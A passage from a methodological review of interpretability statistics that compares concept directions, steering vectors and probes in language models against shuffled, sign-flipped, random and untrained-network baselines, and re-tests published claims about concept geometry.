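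The covariance-matched comparison showed that the fitted direction had more effect than a typical direction in the model, but the scrambled comparison showed that most of this advantage didn't require correct labels. This may be because a scrambled fit still averages activation differences between cues, so it finds directions along which activations change when any cue changes. The scrambling was imperfect because it also changed which answers the fit compared with one another. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the study did not establish an influence, and the remaining 24 to 39% of the effect could be real.

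### When shuffling is too easy to beat

Shuffling can be too lenient if it destroys structure that any analysis of similar data would find. In *PHYSSAE*, for example, Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026) trained small neural networks to solve physics equations, such as those for heat flow and shock waves, and searched the hidden layers for features that tracked known physical quantities. They tested 25 quantities, such as the slope of the solution, for six equations.

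Shuffling a smooth quantity's values across points in space and time underestimates how strongly it would correlate with another smooth pattern by chance. Two smooth patterns often correlate by accident, but a shuffled pattern is no longer smooth and correlates with almost nothing. The physical quantities vary smoothly, and so do the outputs of almost any network of this kind. The real matches could therefore be partly accidental, even though all 25 beat the shuffled ones by more than five standard deviations.

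For the stricter baseline, Patil and colleagues repeated the whole analysis on 20 other networks, five untrained and 15 trained on different equations. The best single feature beat the 95th percentile of this baseline for only 13 of the 25 quantities, and a linear probe on the whole layer did so for 16. About one of the 25 would pass by chance, so many of the matches did come from training.

A network can fail the stricter test and still contain the information. No single feature for the heat equation passed, because the solution is a smooth bell curve that any network can represent, yet the network solved the equation to within 0.1%. A network can also pass without working well. The best features for all four quantities of a fast-moving wave passed, although that network's solution had an error of 98%. The strongest evidence came from three new equations, for which Patil's team registered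 predictions in advance, and 23 of the 24 individual checks succeeded. In one case, a probe recovered a term of the equation with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.99, compared with 0.15 at the 95th percentile of the baseline.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* reports an overlap of 0.698 between the main directions of variation in two model families. Shuffling the words gave an overlap of only 0.025, but randomising the direction of each word's displacement while keeping its length gave 0.636. About 91% of the overlap therefore came from the lengths, and comparing it only with the shuffled baseline would overstate the agreement. Sign flips avoid this problem for contrast pairs because they keep the length of every pair difference.

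### Unrelated concepts

Even perfectly estimated directions for unrelated concepts may not be perpendicular, because they can share effects of the prompt format or broad features such as a positive tone. Scherbakov and colleagues found that their direction for warmth versus coldness had a median cosine of 0.163 with the directions for the other 1,035 concepts, about ten times the isotropic standard deviation. A cosine of 0.2 between warmth and another concept would therefore be weak evidence of a special relation.

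Their collection also shows that concept directions can be distinguishable and still very similar. For each concept, they divided the sine of the angle to its nearest neighbour by the sine of the estimated noise angle in its own direction. This ratio exceeded 2.4 for every concept in all three models. For a typical concept, the agreement between directions from separate sets of 500 pairs implies a noise sine of about 0.08. A ratio of 2.4 would then give a sine of about 0.19 between the concept and its nearest neighbour, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.98.

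Researchers without a large collection can build arbitrary concepts from their own data. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave models a task with eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Four of these splits corresponded to meaningful variables, such as which hidden rule applied, and Zeng and Wang plotted them against the other 31.

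A baseline of arbitrary splits keeps the texts, noise and method the same. But some of the arbitrary splits are related to the meaningful ones. For each split, 16 of the other 34 differ only by exchanging one condition from each group, so their labels have a correlation of 0.5 with the original. This makes the baseline conservative. Even a split that ranked first out of 35 would have a p-value of 1/35, or 0.029.

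### Untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns comparisons with untrained networks into a general hypothesis test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper argues that methods for interpreting AI can produce equally meaningless findings, and that researchers should check whether their method gives the same result on a network that can't have learned anything relevant.

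To run the test, the researcher chooses a statistic, such as a classifier's accuracy, and creates many null networks, for example by replacing the trained weights with random ones. They then run the complete analysis on each null network and count how often one does at least as well as the real network.

In the first of three demonstrations, linear classifiers predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from BERT's activations. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Random networks still pass on information about which words a sentence contains, and a classifier can use that to predict sentiment. In the second demonstration, on parts of speech, classifiers trained on BERT's middle layers did better than those trained on the random networks.

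The third concerned the claim that language models represent geography. In Pythia 160M, a small model, a linear probe predicted the coordinates of places with an R² of about 0.45 from the embeddings (the vectors for the tokens before the first layer) alone. When the embeddings kept their trained values and the rest of the network was random, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained network did better than this baseline by about 25 standard deviations in its final layers, so those layers had learned something about geography, but most of what the probe found was already in the embeddings.

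A concept direction from an untrained network would also separate texts that differ in vocabulary. Comparing a trained network's sycophancy direction with one from an untrained network would show how much of a detector's success depends on more than the words in the texts.

The paper also suggests baselines that take less compute, including partly trained networks and random rotations of the activations. Rotations are little use for cosines, because rotating both directions together leaves their cosine unchanged, and rotating only one gives the isotropic baseline again.

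Patrawala and colleagues used two random baselines that both assumed adjacent layers are independent, but each layer receives what the previous one added. They therefore also examined public checkpoints from the training of OLMo, a language model. The opposing vectors were absent 5% of the way through training and had appeared by 21%, which rules out the architecture alone as the cause.

### Permutation p-values

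Most of these baselines have no formula, so the researcher draws B null results and counts how many are at least as large as the observed one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the standard p-value for this:

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large)/(B + 1)

Adding 1 counts the observed result as one of the draws. If the null hypothesis is true, the observed result is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 values, so the test is valid for any B. With 100 draws, three of which reach the observed cosine, p is 4/101, or 0.04.

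With B random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 draws, 0.0099 for 100 and 0.001 for 999. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares steering effects with 20 null directions of each kind and counts the effects above the 97.5th percentile. A direction with no real effect would exceed all 20 draws 4.8% of the time, rather than the 2.5% the percentile suggests. If none of the study's 109 settings had a real effect, about five would still do so by chance.

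With few pairs, the number of possible sign flips limits how small the p-value can be, and more computing can't lower that limit. Five pairs have 32 patterns of signs, but reversing every sign only changes the sign of the cosine. A test that ignores the cosine's sign therefore has only 16 distinct values, so p can't fall below 1/16, or 0.0625. With ten pairs, p can be as low as 1/512, or about 0.002.

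### Searching many concepts and layers

The largest of many chance cosines is much larger than a typical one. For m independent comparisons it is roughly √(2 ln m) times the chance spread. A more exact calculation gives the cosine, ignoring its sign, that the largest of m comparisons would exceed only 5% of the time:

| Comparisons | 4,096 equally noisy dimensions | 50 equally noisy dimensions |
|---|---|---|
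| 1 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| 171 (one direction against 171 emotions) | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| 14,535 (all pairs of 171 emotions) | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| 465,120 (all pairs at 32 layers) | 0.08 | 0.66 |

In 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, even a very large search would rarely produce a cosine of 0.1. At an effective dimension of 50, a researcher who compared a sycophancy direction with 171 emotions and reported the closest match could get a cosine of 0.4 from noise alone. The last row overstates the effect of searching layers, because neighbouring layers have similar activations, so searching them doesn't give independent chances of a high cosine.

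The salmon's apparent brain activity came from a search of this kind, over many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the error by correlating the principal components of every layer of a randomly initialised BERT with the sentiment of 300 sentences. Several of the correlations have p below 0.05. A standard correction would remove these, but not the success of the sentiment classifiers, which was far too large to be due to chance and disappeared only in comparison with random networks.

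The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 14,535 comparisons the threshold becomes 0.0000034, and a permutation test would need at least 290,699 draws to reach it. A more practical method is to recompute every cosine under the null hypothesis in each draw and record only the largest. An observed cosine is significant if it exceeds 95% of these maxima, so 999 draws are enough. Because each draw uses the same texts for every concept and layer, this method also accounts for the similarity between layers. If some layers have a much lower effective dimension than others, the researcher should first divide each cosine by the spread of its layer's cosines under the null hypothesis, so that the noisiest layer doesn't set the threshold for all of them.

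A researcher can instead make fewer comparisons by choosing the layer with separate data, as Said and colleagues did with ten of their 25 topics, and by naming the concepts to compare before computing any cosines. At an effective dimension of 50, a single planned comparison then needs a cosine of only 0.28 to be significant.

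## Steering effects tested against random and shuffled directions

Adding any large vector to a model's activations disturbs the model, so researchers who want to attribute a change in behaviour to a concept must show that the estimated direction steers better than suitable alternatives. In published tests, steering vectors usually beat isotropic random directions by a wide margin. They do less well against sign-flipped directions, but many of these point close to the original vector, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

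### One steering vector against 960 alternatives

*SteerCheck*, by Luo, Liang and Xuan, provides the most detailed comparison. They tested a CAA direction meant to reduce sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3 14B, measuring how far it shifted the model's scores from the sycophantic answer towards the truthful one on 128 test items. They repeated this with 320 isotropic directions, 320 directions from the eight largest principal components of the activations, and 320 sign-flipped directions.

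Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo's team therefore adjusted the strength of each direction until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts equally, as measured by the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions. For a small strength c and a direction v of length 1, this divergence is about

κ ≈ ½c²·vᵀFv

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions are to movement in each direction. If g is the gradient of the behaviour score, steering changes the score by about c·(v·g). Solving the first equation for c gives

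change in score ≈ √(2κ)·(v·g)/√(vᵀFv)

With κ fixed, directions differ only in how much they change the behaviour for the same disturbance elsewhere. The steering vector raised the score by 4.23. The alternatives compare as follows:

| Directions | 95th percentile of effect | Number that beat the steering vector | Adjusted p | Spread of cosines with the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0.014 |
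| Principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0.34 |
| Sign-flipped | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 0.58 |

Luo's team had set a threshold of 0.01 in advance, so the steering vector passed the first two comparisons and narrowly failed the third. Four of the 320 sign-flipped directions beat it, which gives a p-value of 5/321, or 0.0156. If two had beaten it, the p-value would have been 0.0093, below the threshold. With only 320 draws, the true share of sign-flipped directions that beat the steering vector could be between about 0.3% and 3.2%.

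Adding the steering vector raised the score by 4.23, while adding isotropic directions raised it by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% as much. The formula predicts an average of zero for isotropic directions, because v and −v are equally likely, so this rise must come from nonlinear effects of disturbing the model. Subtracting the steering vector lowered the score by 3.90, so the part of its effect that reverses with the sign is (4.23 + 3.90)/2, or about 4.07, which is 96% of the total. The isotropic result therefore doesn't imply that a quarter of the steering vector's effect is generic.

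The audit also tested whether steering backfires badly on individual items. The statistic was the seventh-smallest of the 128 changes, roughly the fifth percentile. The steering vector scored −1.50 and failed against all three kinds of direction, with adjusted p-values of 0.97, 0.87 and 0.79. Ignoring the correction for multiple tests, the 0.97 means that about 97% of isotropic directions did at least as well. A strong vector can raise the average and still do more harm in its worst cases than a weak one. Luo's team did not measure how good a vector would have to be to pass this test, so they treat the result as a failure to establish specificity, not as evidence against it.

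### Why flipped directions resemble the original

Sign-flipped directions average to zero, but each one can still point largely along the steering vector or against it. Let m be the steering vector scaled to length 1, and let pᵢ = dᵢ·m be the component of pair difference i along it. A sign-flipped direction is

w = (s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ)/n

where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The component of w along m is the average of the sᵢpᵢ. Its mean is zero and its standard deviation is rms(p)/√n, where rms stands for root mean square, the square root of the average square. The length of w is typically rms(‖d‖)/√n, because the products between different pairs cancel on average. Dividing the component by the length removes √n:

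spread of cos(w, m) ≈ A = rms(p)/rms(‖d‖)

For the Qwen3 direction, A was 0.61 and the measured spread was 0.58. A quarter of the sign-flipped directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the steering vector.

More pairs do not reduce this spread, because they shorten w and its component along m at the same rate, which leaves the cosine the same size. If τ² is 1.7 and the researcher has 128 pairs, a sign-flipped mean is about a seventh as long as the real one. But the researcher has to scale it up for a fair steering test, which enlarges its component along m by the same factor. Comparing lengths before rescaling would be a much more sensitive test of whether the pairs differ consistently, although it would not measure effects on behaviour.

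The noise ratio largely determines A. If the noise spreads over many dimensions, A approaches 1/√(1 + τ²) as the number of pairs grows:

| Noise ratio τ² | A with many pairs | Sign-flipped directions with a cosine above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 3% |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.1% |

The sign-flip null is therefore closer to the direction it is meant to test when the pairs are cleaner. Braun found that behaviours with high directional agreement are easier to steer. These behaviours also have a high A, so their sign-flipped directions are the hardest to distinguish from the original.

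A small sample raises A just as it raises directional agreement. In the ten-pair sycophancy study, A would be 0.43 instead of 0.30.

Luo's team checked the formula in 21 settings (three sets of contrast pairs at seven layers each). For each setting, they simulated 4,000 sign-flipped directions, which requires only the stored activations. The measured spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. Its correlation with A was 0.98, and the two differed by 0.075 on average. A signal-to-noise formula from an earlier draft had matched the original setting by coincidence, but its correlation across the 21 settings was 0.26.

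All 21 settings come from two related series of Qwen models, so they don't show that every contrastive direction has such a high A. The formula also becomes less accurate when the pair differences vary greatly in length.

### Weak specificity or a null that is too close

One of two possible explanations for the failed comparison is that the steering vector is not very specific. Sign-flipped directions are computed without regard to which text in each pair is the sycophantic one, yet 5% of them had at least 97% of the steering vector's effect. When Luo's team pooled all 960 directions, those with a cosine of about 0.3 with the steering vector, an angle of more than 70 degrees, had 73% of its effect on average.

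The other explanation is that the null contains near-copies of the steering vector. The four sign-flipped directions that beat the steering vector had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. About 16 of the 320 had a cosine of at least 0.875, and the test passes only if no more than two directions of any kind beat the steering vector. Even a vector that represented its concept perfectly could fail the test because of these near-copies.

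Most of the null's strength seems to come from its resemblance to the steering vector, though the pooled results allow only a rough check. Removing the isotropic directions from the three groups with average cosines nearest zero leaves 209 directions, all from the principal-component and sign-flipped sets. Their mean effect was 1.60, or 38% of the steering vector's. This is more than the 26.5% for isotropic directions, but far below the effects of the best sign-flipped directions. Among the sign-flipped directions, the rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94.

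The audit also included directions constructed to have a known cosine with the gradient of the behaviour score. The CAA direction has a cosine of 0.154 with this gradient. Constructed directions with a cosine of 0.15 raised the score by 3.94 but did not reliably exceed the 95th percentile of all three nulls, whereas those with a cosine of 0.20 did. This version of the test used a looser threshold and only 100 directions of each kind, so it is not directly comparable with the main result, but it shows that the comparison can miss effective directions.

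The p-value is valid even though the flipped directions resemble the real one. If swapping the texts within a pair made no systematic difference, the real labelling would be one of the possible patterns of signs, and 0.0156 would be a correct p-value however close the flipped directions were. But the resemblance limits what a researcher can conclude when a direction fails the test. Passing would not have ruled out a consistent confound either, because the truthful answer in these pairs always begins with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes".

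The second explanation fits the failed test better, but it doesn't support a strong claim about the exact direction. At this strength, directions about 46 degrees from the steering vector (a cosine of about 0.69) still produced 91% of its effect, and directions with a cosine of 0.90 produced 97%.

The sampling noise in a direction estimated from few pairs consists of randomly weighted pair differences, much like a sign-flipped direction. If the profile holds elsewhere, a ten-pair estimate 45 degrees from the true direction could steer almost as well as the true direction. That would help explain why Bas and Novak found ten examples sufficient at low strengths. However, the profile covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, and Luo's team computed it after seeing the main results.

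### Positive controls and new data

Luo's team ran positive controls to check that a vector could pass the tests. They used one direction for continuing English text in French and another for removing toxic language. They tested both in Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek V2 Lite, with 512 test items and 999 comparison directions of each kind. The French direction passed every comparison in both models, including the test for backfiring. The detoxification direction passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

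However, these controls flipped signs differently, with exactly eight positive and eight negative signs in every block of 16 pairs. Balanced signs cancel whatever the pair differences have in common, so the component of a flipped direction along m depends only on how much the pᵢ vary, not on their average. Balanced flips should therefore usually produce fewer near-copies, so the controls show that a vector can pass the full procedure, but not that one could have passed the original version. Another drawback of balancing is that the null can no longer produce the real labelling, in which every sign is positive. None of the three passes remained a pass in a sensitivity analysis that allowed a modest departure from random signs.

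Results on new data were mixed. For a set of factual claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the team built new directions and tested them on 1,024 items:

- In Qwen3 14B, steering shifted the scores towards the correct answer by 0.37, but did not significantly increase the number of correct choices. Against sign-flipped directions, the shift had an unadjusted p-value of 0.18.
- In DeepSeek V2 Lite, neither measure passed.
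- In Gemma 3 27B, steering shifted the scores the wrong way, by 0.13.

Luo's team then applied the Qwen and DeepSeek directions to 64 science facts, each with one prompt where the user was wrong and one where the user was right. They scored the answers in two ways, giving four combinations of model and score. Steering raised the score in all four when the user was wrong. It lowered the score in three when the user was right, which is what a general tendency to contradict the user would do. Buchan found a similar push towards disagreement in Llama 3.

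In human ratings of free-form answers, steering raised DeepSeek's share of factually correct answers by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, without reducing it when the user was right. Qwen's share rose by only 1.6 points when the user was wrong, which could easily be chance. On the answer scores, however, Qwen was the only model with a combination that passed both conditions, so which model appeared to benefit depended on the measure.

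### A comparison across 109 settings

*How Far Can You Steer?* covers many more behaviours and reports more favourable results for CAA. Raj computed vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each vector was computed from 204 to 900 pairs. Raj chose the layer and strength on separate data and limited how much accuracy could fall on general benchmarks. This produced 109 distinct settings, some of which strengthened a behaviour while others weakened it.

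On new questions, CAA moved the probability of the relevant answer in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.105 to 0.144. The average for every kind of control was below 0.004. For each setting, Raj drew 20 isotropic directions of the same length, 20 sign-flipped directions, and 20 random directions matched for their disturbance of unrelated prompts. CAA exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the controls in the following numbers of settings:

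| Control | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic, same length | 22 of 23 | 29 of 32 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 24 | 105 of 109 (96%) |
| Random, same disturbance | 21 of 23 | 27 of 32 | 24 of 30 | 20 of 24 | 92 of 109 (84%) |
| Sign-flipped | 22 of 23 | 17 of 32 | 21 of 30 | 19 of 24 | 79 of 109 (72%) |

The averages make the controls look weaker than they are. A sign-flipped direction is as likely to point against the original as along it, so the effects cancel in the average even if each one is large. Averaging over settings that strengthen and weaken behaviours also removes any generic shift, such as the one that gave isotropic directions 26.5% of the effect in Qwen3 14B. The upper percentiles don't have this problem, and by that measure sign-flipped directions were the hardest control to beat. In Llama 3.1, they matched or beat CAA's advantage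 in nearly half of the settings.

Raj does not report the cosines between the sign-flipped directions and the originals. These cosines could explain the lower share, since Raj also rescaled the sign-flipped directions to the length of the CAA vector. Computing A for each vector would show whether the 30 failures occurred mainly where the null was closest to the original.

With only 20 draws per control, about five of the 109 settings would pass by chance. Raj treats the percentages as descriptive, and the 109 settings reuse only 28 vectors, one for each behaviour in each model. But chance can't explain a 72% pass rate. Together, these results are strong evidence that the labels matter on average, though they don't establish this for each vector.

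Cosine similarity predicted effects less well between behaviours. Raj steered with one behaviour's vector and measured a different behaviour 1,176 times, using vectors of the same length relative to the activations. The rank correlation between the vectors' cosine and the resulting change was 0.29, compared with 0.94 among the sign-flipped directions in Qwen3 14B. This correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, since the real assignment of behaviours to vectors gave the highest correlation of all 5,040 possible assignments. But the absolute size of the cosine was almost unrelated to the size of the effect.

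### Specificity in Llama but not in Qwen

The same method can produce a specific vector in one setting and a non-specific one in another. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested function vectors, which come from the average output of a few attention heads (the components that move information between tokens). They gave Llama 3.1 8B examples of English-to-Spanish translation with the answers shuffled, then added a function vector to restore the task. In Qwen2.5 7B, the task was to put verbs into the past tense.

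To check specificity, they tried four other directions of the same length on the same 64 prompts per model. They expressed each effect as a share of the improvement from copying in the activations of a correct prompt at every remaining layer:

| Direction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Function vector for a different task | −0.03 | 0.67 |
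| Correct minus shuffled activation, same prompt | −0.10 | 0.61 |
| Correct minus shuffled activation, average over other prompts | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Random | −0.32 | 0.18 |

In Llama, only the task's own vector worked. In Qwen, the task's own vector clearly beat the random direction, but the vector for a different task worked at least as well, so the effect was not specific to the task. With only a random control, the effect in Qwen would have wrongly appeared to be task-specific.

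The difference may come from the tasks as much as from the models, because Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer in each model. The function vectors were also 26 times as long as the natural difference between a correct and a shuffled prompt in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen. At the natural length, neither vector had much effect.

The average in the fourth row is an ordinary difference in means from 45 pairs of prompts. Its effect in Llama was indistinguishable from zero, although the layer and strength had been chosen to suit the function vector. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this, because each prompt's own difference worked no better.

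### Too few random directions

Many studies use too few random directions to reach statistical significance in any single case. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, removed concept directions from the activations of 29 models instead of adding them. Removing a direction u of length 1 from an activation h replaces h with h − (h·u)u. Henry then measured how well the final layer still separated texts with the concept from texts without it.

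Removing the concept direction reduced the separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. In each of 472 combinations of model and concept, it reduced the separation more than removing any of the ten random directions did. With only ten random directions, the smallest possible p-value for a single combination is 1/11, or about 0.09, so no combination could be significant at 0.05 on its own without at least 19. But the same result in every combination, across 29 models, is very unlikely to occur by chance.

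Isotropic directions are very easy to beat in this test. In d dimensions, a random direction accounts for on average only 1/d of any vector's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. Henry notes that the random result mostly reflects the model's width, and that doubling the width would double the ratio between the two reductions. Henry also left out 21 combinations in which removing the concept direction did not reduce the separation, and the remaining ones were almost certain to beat a random direction. Sign-flipped directions would have been a much harder test.

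*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses only five random vectors, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6. Its average results hardly depend on which random vector it uses, so more of them would have made little difference to these averages. With the original answer labels, the standardised advantage of the CAA vector over the random ones ranged from 4.84 to 5.06. Reversing the labels removed this advantage, with values from −0.17 to 0.18.

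### Random directions that steer

A single random direction can have a substantial effect. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steered OLMo 3.1 32B's stories towards or away from social events (events that change relationships between characters). At the second-highest strength, adding the direction raised the share of social events by 17.1 percentage points and subtracting it lowered the share by 24.4. One random direction, perpendicular to the steering direction, lowered the share by 6.6 points at that strength and by 7.8 at the highest.

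Subtracting the direction had the larger effect when compared with unsteered stories, but adding it had the larger effect when compared with the random direction (23.7 points versus 17.8). Another random direction might have shifted the share by a different amount or the opposite way, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a single random direction is a limited control.

Random directions become much more effective when the steering strength depends on the context. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, tested 11 tasks, such as answering in C++ and reasoning step by step. They compared a fixed strength with one that a learned vector calculates from each activation. In Qwen2.5 7B, the average success rates were:

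| Direction | Fixed strength | Learned strength |
|---|---|---|
| From a classifier | 65% | 87% |
| Random | 32% | 72% |

With learned strengths, random directions were competitive with the classifier's directions on six of the 11 tasks. In Qwen, they did better on average than the classifier's directions at a fixed strength. The learned vectors probably supply the task information that a random direction lacks. In this model, they contain about 100,000 adjustable numbers, which Hsu and colleagues trained on ten example completions per task. Successful steering with a learned strength is therefore weak evidence that the direction itself represents the task.

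The same study shows that random directions can also detect concepts well. Hsu's team projected activations onto each direction and trained a simple classifier on the result. Averaged over layers, random directions detected the concepts with 66 to 68% accuracy, compared with 93 to 97% for directions from a classifier. At the best layer for each task, random directions reached 87 to 95% on average. When activations vary mostly along a few dimensions and the concept affects one of them, even a random direction can pick up the difference, and choosing the best of many layers raises the accuracy further. A researcher who reports a detector's accuracy at its best layer should therefore compare it with random directions at their best layer.

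## Published claims about the geometry of concepts, re-tested

Some of the best-known findings about concept directions concern only their geometry, such as which concepts are perpendicular or whether different models arrange concepts similarly. Weak baselines are a particular problem for these findings because no change in the model's behaviour can disprove them. Re-tests with stricter baselines have usually supported part of the original claim, though often a weaker part.

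### Simplices and right angles

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the last step of Gemma 2B, in which the model compares its final activation with a stored 2,048-entry vector, called an unembedding vector, for each of 256,000 tokens. They represented a concept such as "mammal" by a vector computed from the unembedding vectors of mammal words. In their original abstract, which covered 957 concepts from the word database WordNet, they reported that simple categories form simplices, the generalisation of triangles and tetrahedra, and that hierarchically related concepts are orthogonal. More exactly, the vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the vector for "animal", because a push towards "animal" should favour all animal words equally, without favouring mammals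 over birds.

Before measuring angles, the team whitened the vectors by subtracting their mean and rescaling them to vary equally in every direction. Whitening raises the effective dimension of the vocabulary to its maximum, 2,048, so the cosines expected by chance between words have a spread of only about 0.02.

Critics ran the same analysis on emotion words and on five categories of about 100 random words each, which should not have this structure. The random categories also formed simplices and had the same right angles. The right angles also appeared for joy and sadness, which the critics expected to point in roughly opposite directions. Random unembedding vectors from an untrained model gave the same shapes.

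The simplices can arise without any structure in language. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. In 2,048 dimensions, up to 2,049 points almost always form a simplex, whatever they represent. A simplex's size is more informative than its shape. The average of 100 unrelated whitened vectors has a length of about √(2,048/100), or 4.5, and it keeps shrinking as words are added. For a real category, the length of the average instead settles at the length of the component its words share.

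The right angles can arise because the parent concept includes the child's words. Suppose that a child has n words, that its parent has N words including those n, and that all the word vectors are perpendicular with squared length L. Let c and p be the two averages. Each shared word has a weight of 1/n in c and 1/N in p, so

c·p = n·L/(nN) = L/N

p·p = N·L/N² = L/N

The dot products c · p and p · p are equal, so c − p is perpendicular to p for any words. Park and colleagues give essentially this derivation in an appendix to the final version of their paper. The same kind of overlap inflated Braun's convergence cosines.

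### The reply and its new baselines

Park agreed with the critics that the original experiments had too few baselines and described new ones from a second version of the paper. Park also computed separate vectors for joy and sadness from the critics' word lists and found a cosine of 0.22 between them, about ten times the spread expected by chance. So the two are related, as one would expect of concepts that share the parent "emotion".

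In the most informative new baseline, the team shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words. With every word included, the shuffled vectors still gave right angles, because the concepts' word sets still overlapped. The team then computed each concept's vector from a separately drawn 70% of its words. The cosines stayed near zero for the real vectors but moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

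Noise alone predicts this −0.2. With 70% samples, p·p rises to L/(0.7N), while c·p stays at L/N on average. If the parent has two to four times as many words as the child, the expected cosine is between −0.24 and −0.16. The real vectors behave differently because the words in a category share a component that both samples recover. Two other results support this explanation. Words left out when estimating a concept's vector still scored close to the predicted value on it, and sibling concepts such as "bird" and "mammal" had substantial cosines. Both effects disappeared after shuffling, so high dimension and whitening can't explain everything in the paper.

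Another baseline replaced the true parent with a random concept, which moved the cosine far from zero. But any two perpendicular vectors of equal length would give −0.71 in this test, so the baseline shows only that a concept has more in common with its parent than with a random concept.

None of these baselines tests whether the hierarchy matters. Suppose we merge mammals, tools and currencies into one nonsense parent. If their three vectors are perpendicular, have equal squared length S and come from equally many words, the parent's vector is their average. Its squared length and its dot product with each child are both S/3, so the test again gives a perfect right angle. Drawing 70% samples would barely change this, because the three categories are real and their vectors are reproducible. Park's estimator is not a plain average, but it resembles one in whitened space, so the argument should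 hold approximately. A stricter baseline would regroup real categories under random parents and recompute the parents' vectors.

Park and colleagues also tested adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" to the final activation. This raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. Individual pairs of reptile and mammal words shifted by more, with a standard deviation of 1.2. A random direction of the same length would shift random pairs of words by about 1.4, so the direction seems neutral between the two kinds of animal. However, they used the same words to estimate the direction and to test it.

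*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for the right angles. Nava and Wyart built artificial word vectors without a language model, assuming only that two words appear together less often the further apart they are in WordNet. As in Gemma, parents and children in these vectors were nearly at right angles in Park's sense, while shuffled parents were not. They conclude that the geometry is real but could follow from word statistics, without any mechanism specific to hierarchies.

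The re-tests support only the claim that words in a category share a reproducible component and that related categories share more of it than unrelated ones. The critics are right that simplices and right angles don't show that a model has organised its concepts into a hierarchy. The right angles also depend on whitening, since Park's team did not find them without it. The abstract of their final version describes categories as polytopes, a much broader class of shapes than simplices, and an appendix restricts the simplex claim to categories whose probabilities the model can vary freely.

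### Whitening and transfer between languages

If whitening reveals the geometry that a model uses for meaning, it might also help carry a concept direction from one language to another. Park's team had not claimed this, but Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tried to show it in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, using 17 models and four language pairs. They whitened the vectors of both languages, found the rotation that best aligned them, and used it to convert a direction from the source language. They then measured the cosine between the converted direction and the one computed in the target language.

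Whitening depends on a covariance matrix, which has directions (eigenvectors) and a variance along each one (eigenvalues). Acharya and colleagues used a baseline that kept the real eigenvalues but replaced the eigenvectors with random ones. If the real eigenvectors are meaningful, whitening should work better with them than with the random ones.

Whitening with the real eigenvectors did no better than whitening with random ones. Across 68 combinations of model and language pair, real whitening beat plain rotation 50.3% of the time and the random version did so 51.0% of the time (p = 0.95). The average gains in cosine were 0.0009 and 0.0010. If the 68 combinations are treated as independent, these figures rule out an advantage of more than about 0.006 for the real eigenvectors. The 50.3% win rate also suggests that whitening had no benefit over plain rotation, so there was none to attribute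 to the eigenvalues, as Acharya and colleagues do.

The same experiment also led to a positive finding, that concept directions avoid the eigenvectors along which the unembedding vectors vary most. The score is zero if a direction's squared length is spread across the eigenvectors in the same way as the variance, and negative if more of it lies along low-variance eigenvectors. The average score over 27 concepts, mostly grammatical and simple semantic contrasts, was negative in all 17 models.

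Zero is the wrong baseline for this score, though. An isotropic random direction spreads its squared length evenly over the eigenvectors, so most of it falls on the many low-variance ones and its score is negative too. The paper reports suitable random scores for some models:

| Directions | Model | Concepts | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.396 | −0.186 |
| Difference in means | Qwen2.5 3B | −0.272 | −0.175 |
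| Difference in means | Qwen3 0.6B | −0.216 | −0.170 |
| Linear classifier | Qwen2.5 3B | −0.185 | −0.175 |
| Unembedding differences | Gemma 2 2B | +0.073 | −0.117 |
| Unembedding differences | Llama 3.2 1B | +0.103 | −0.124 |

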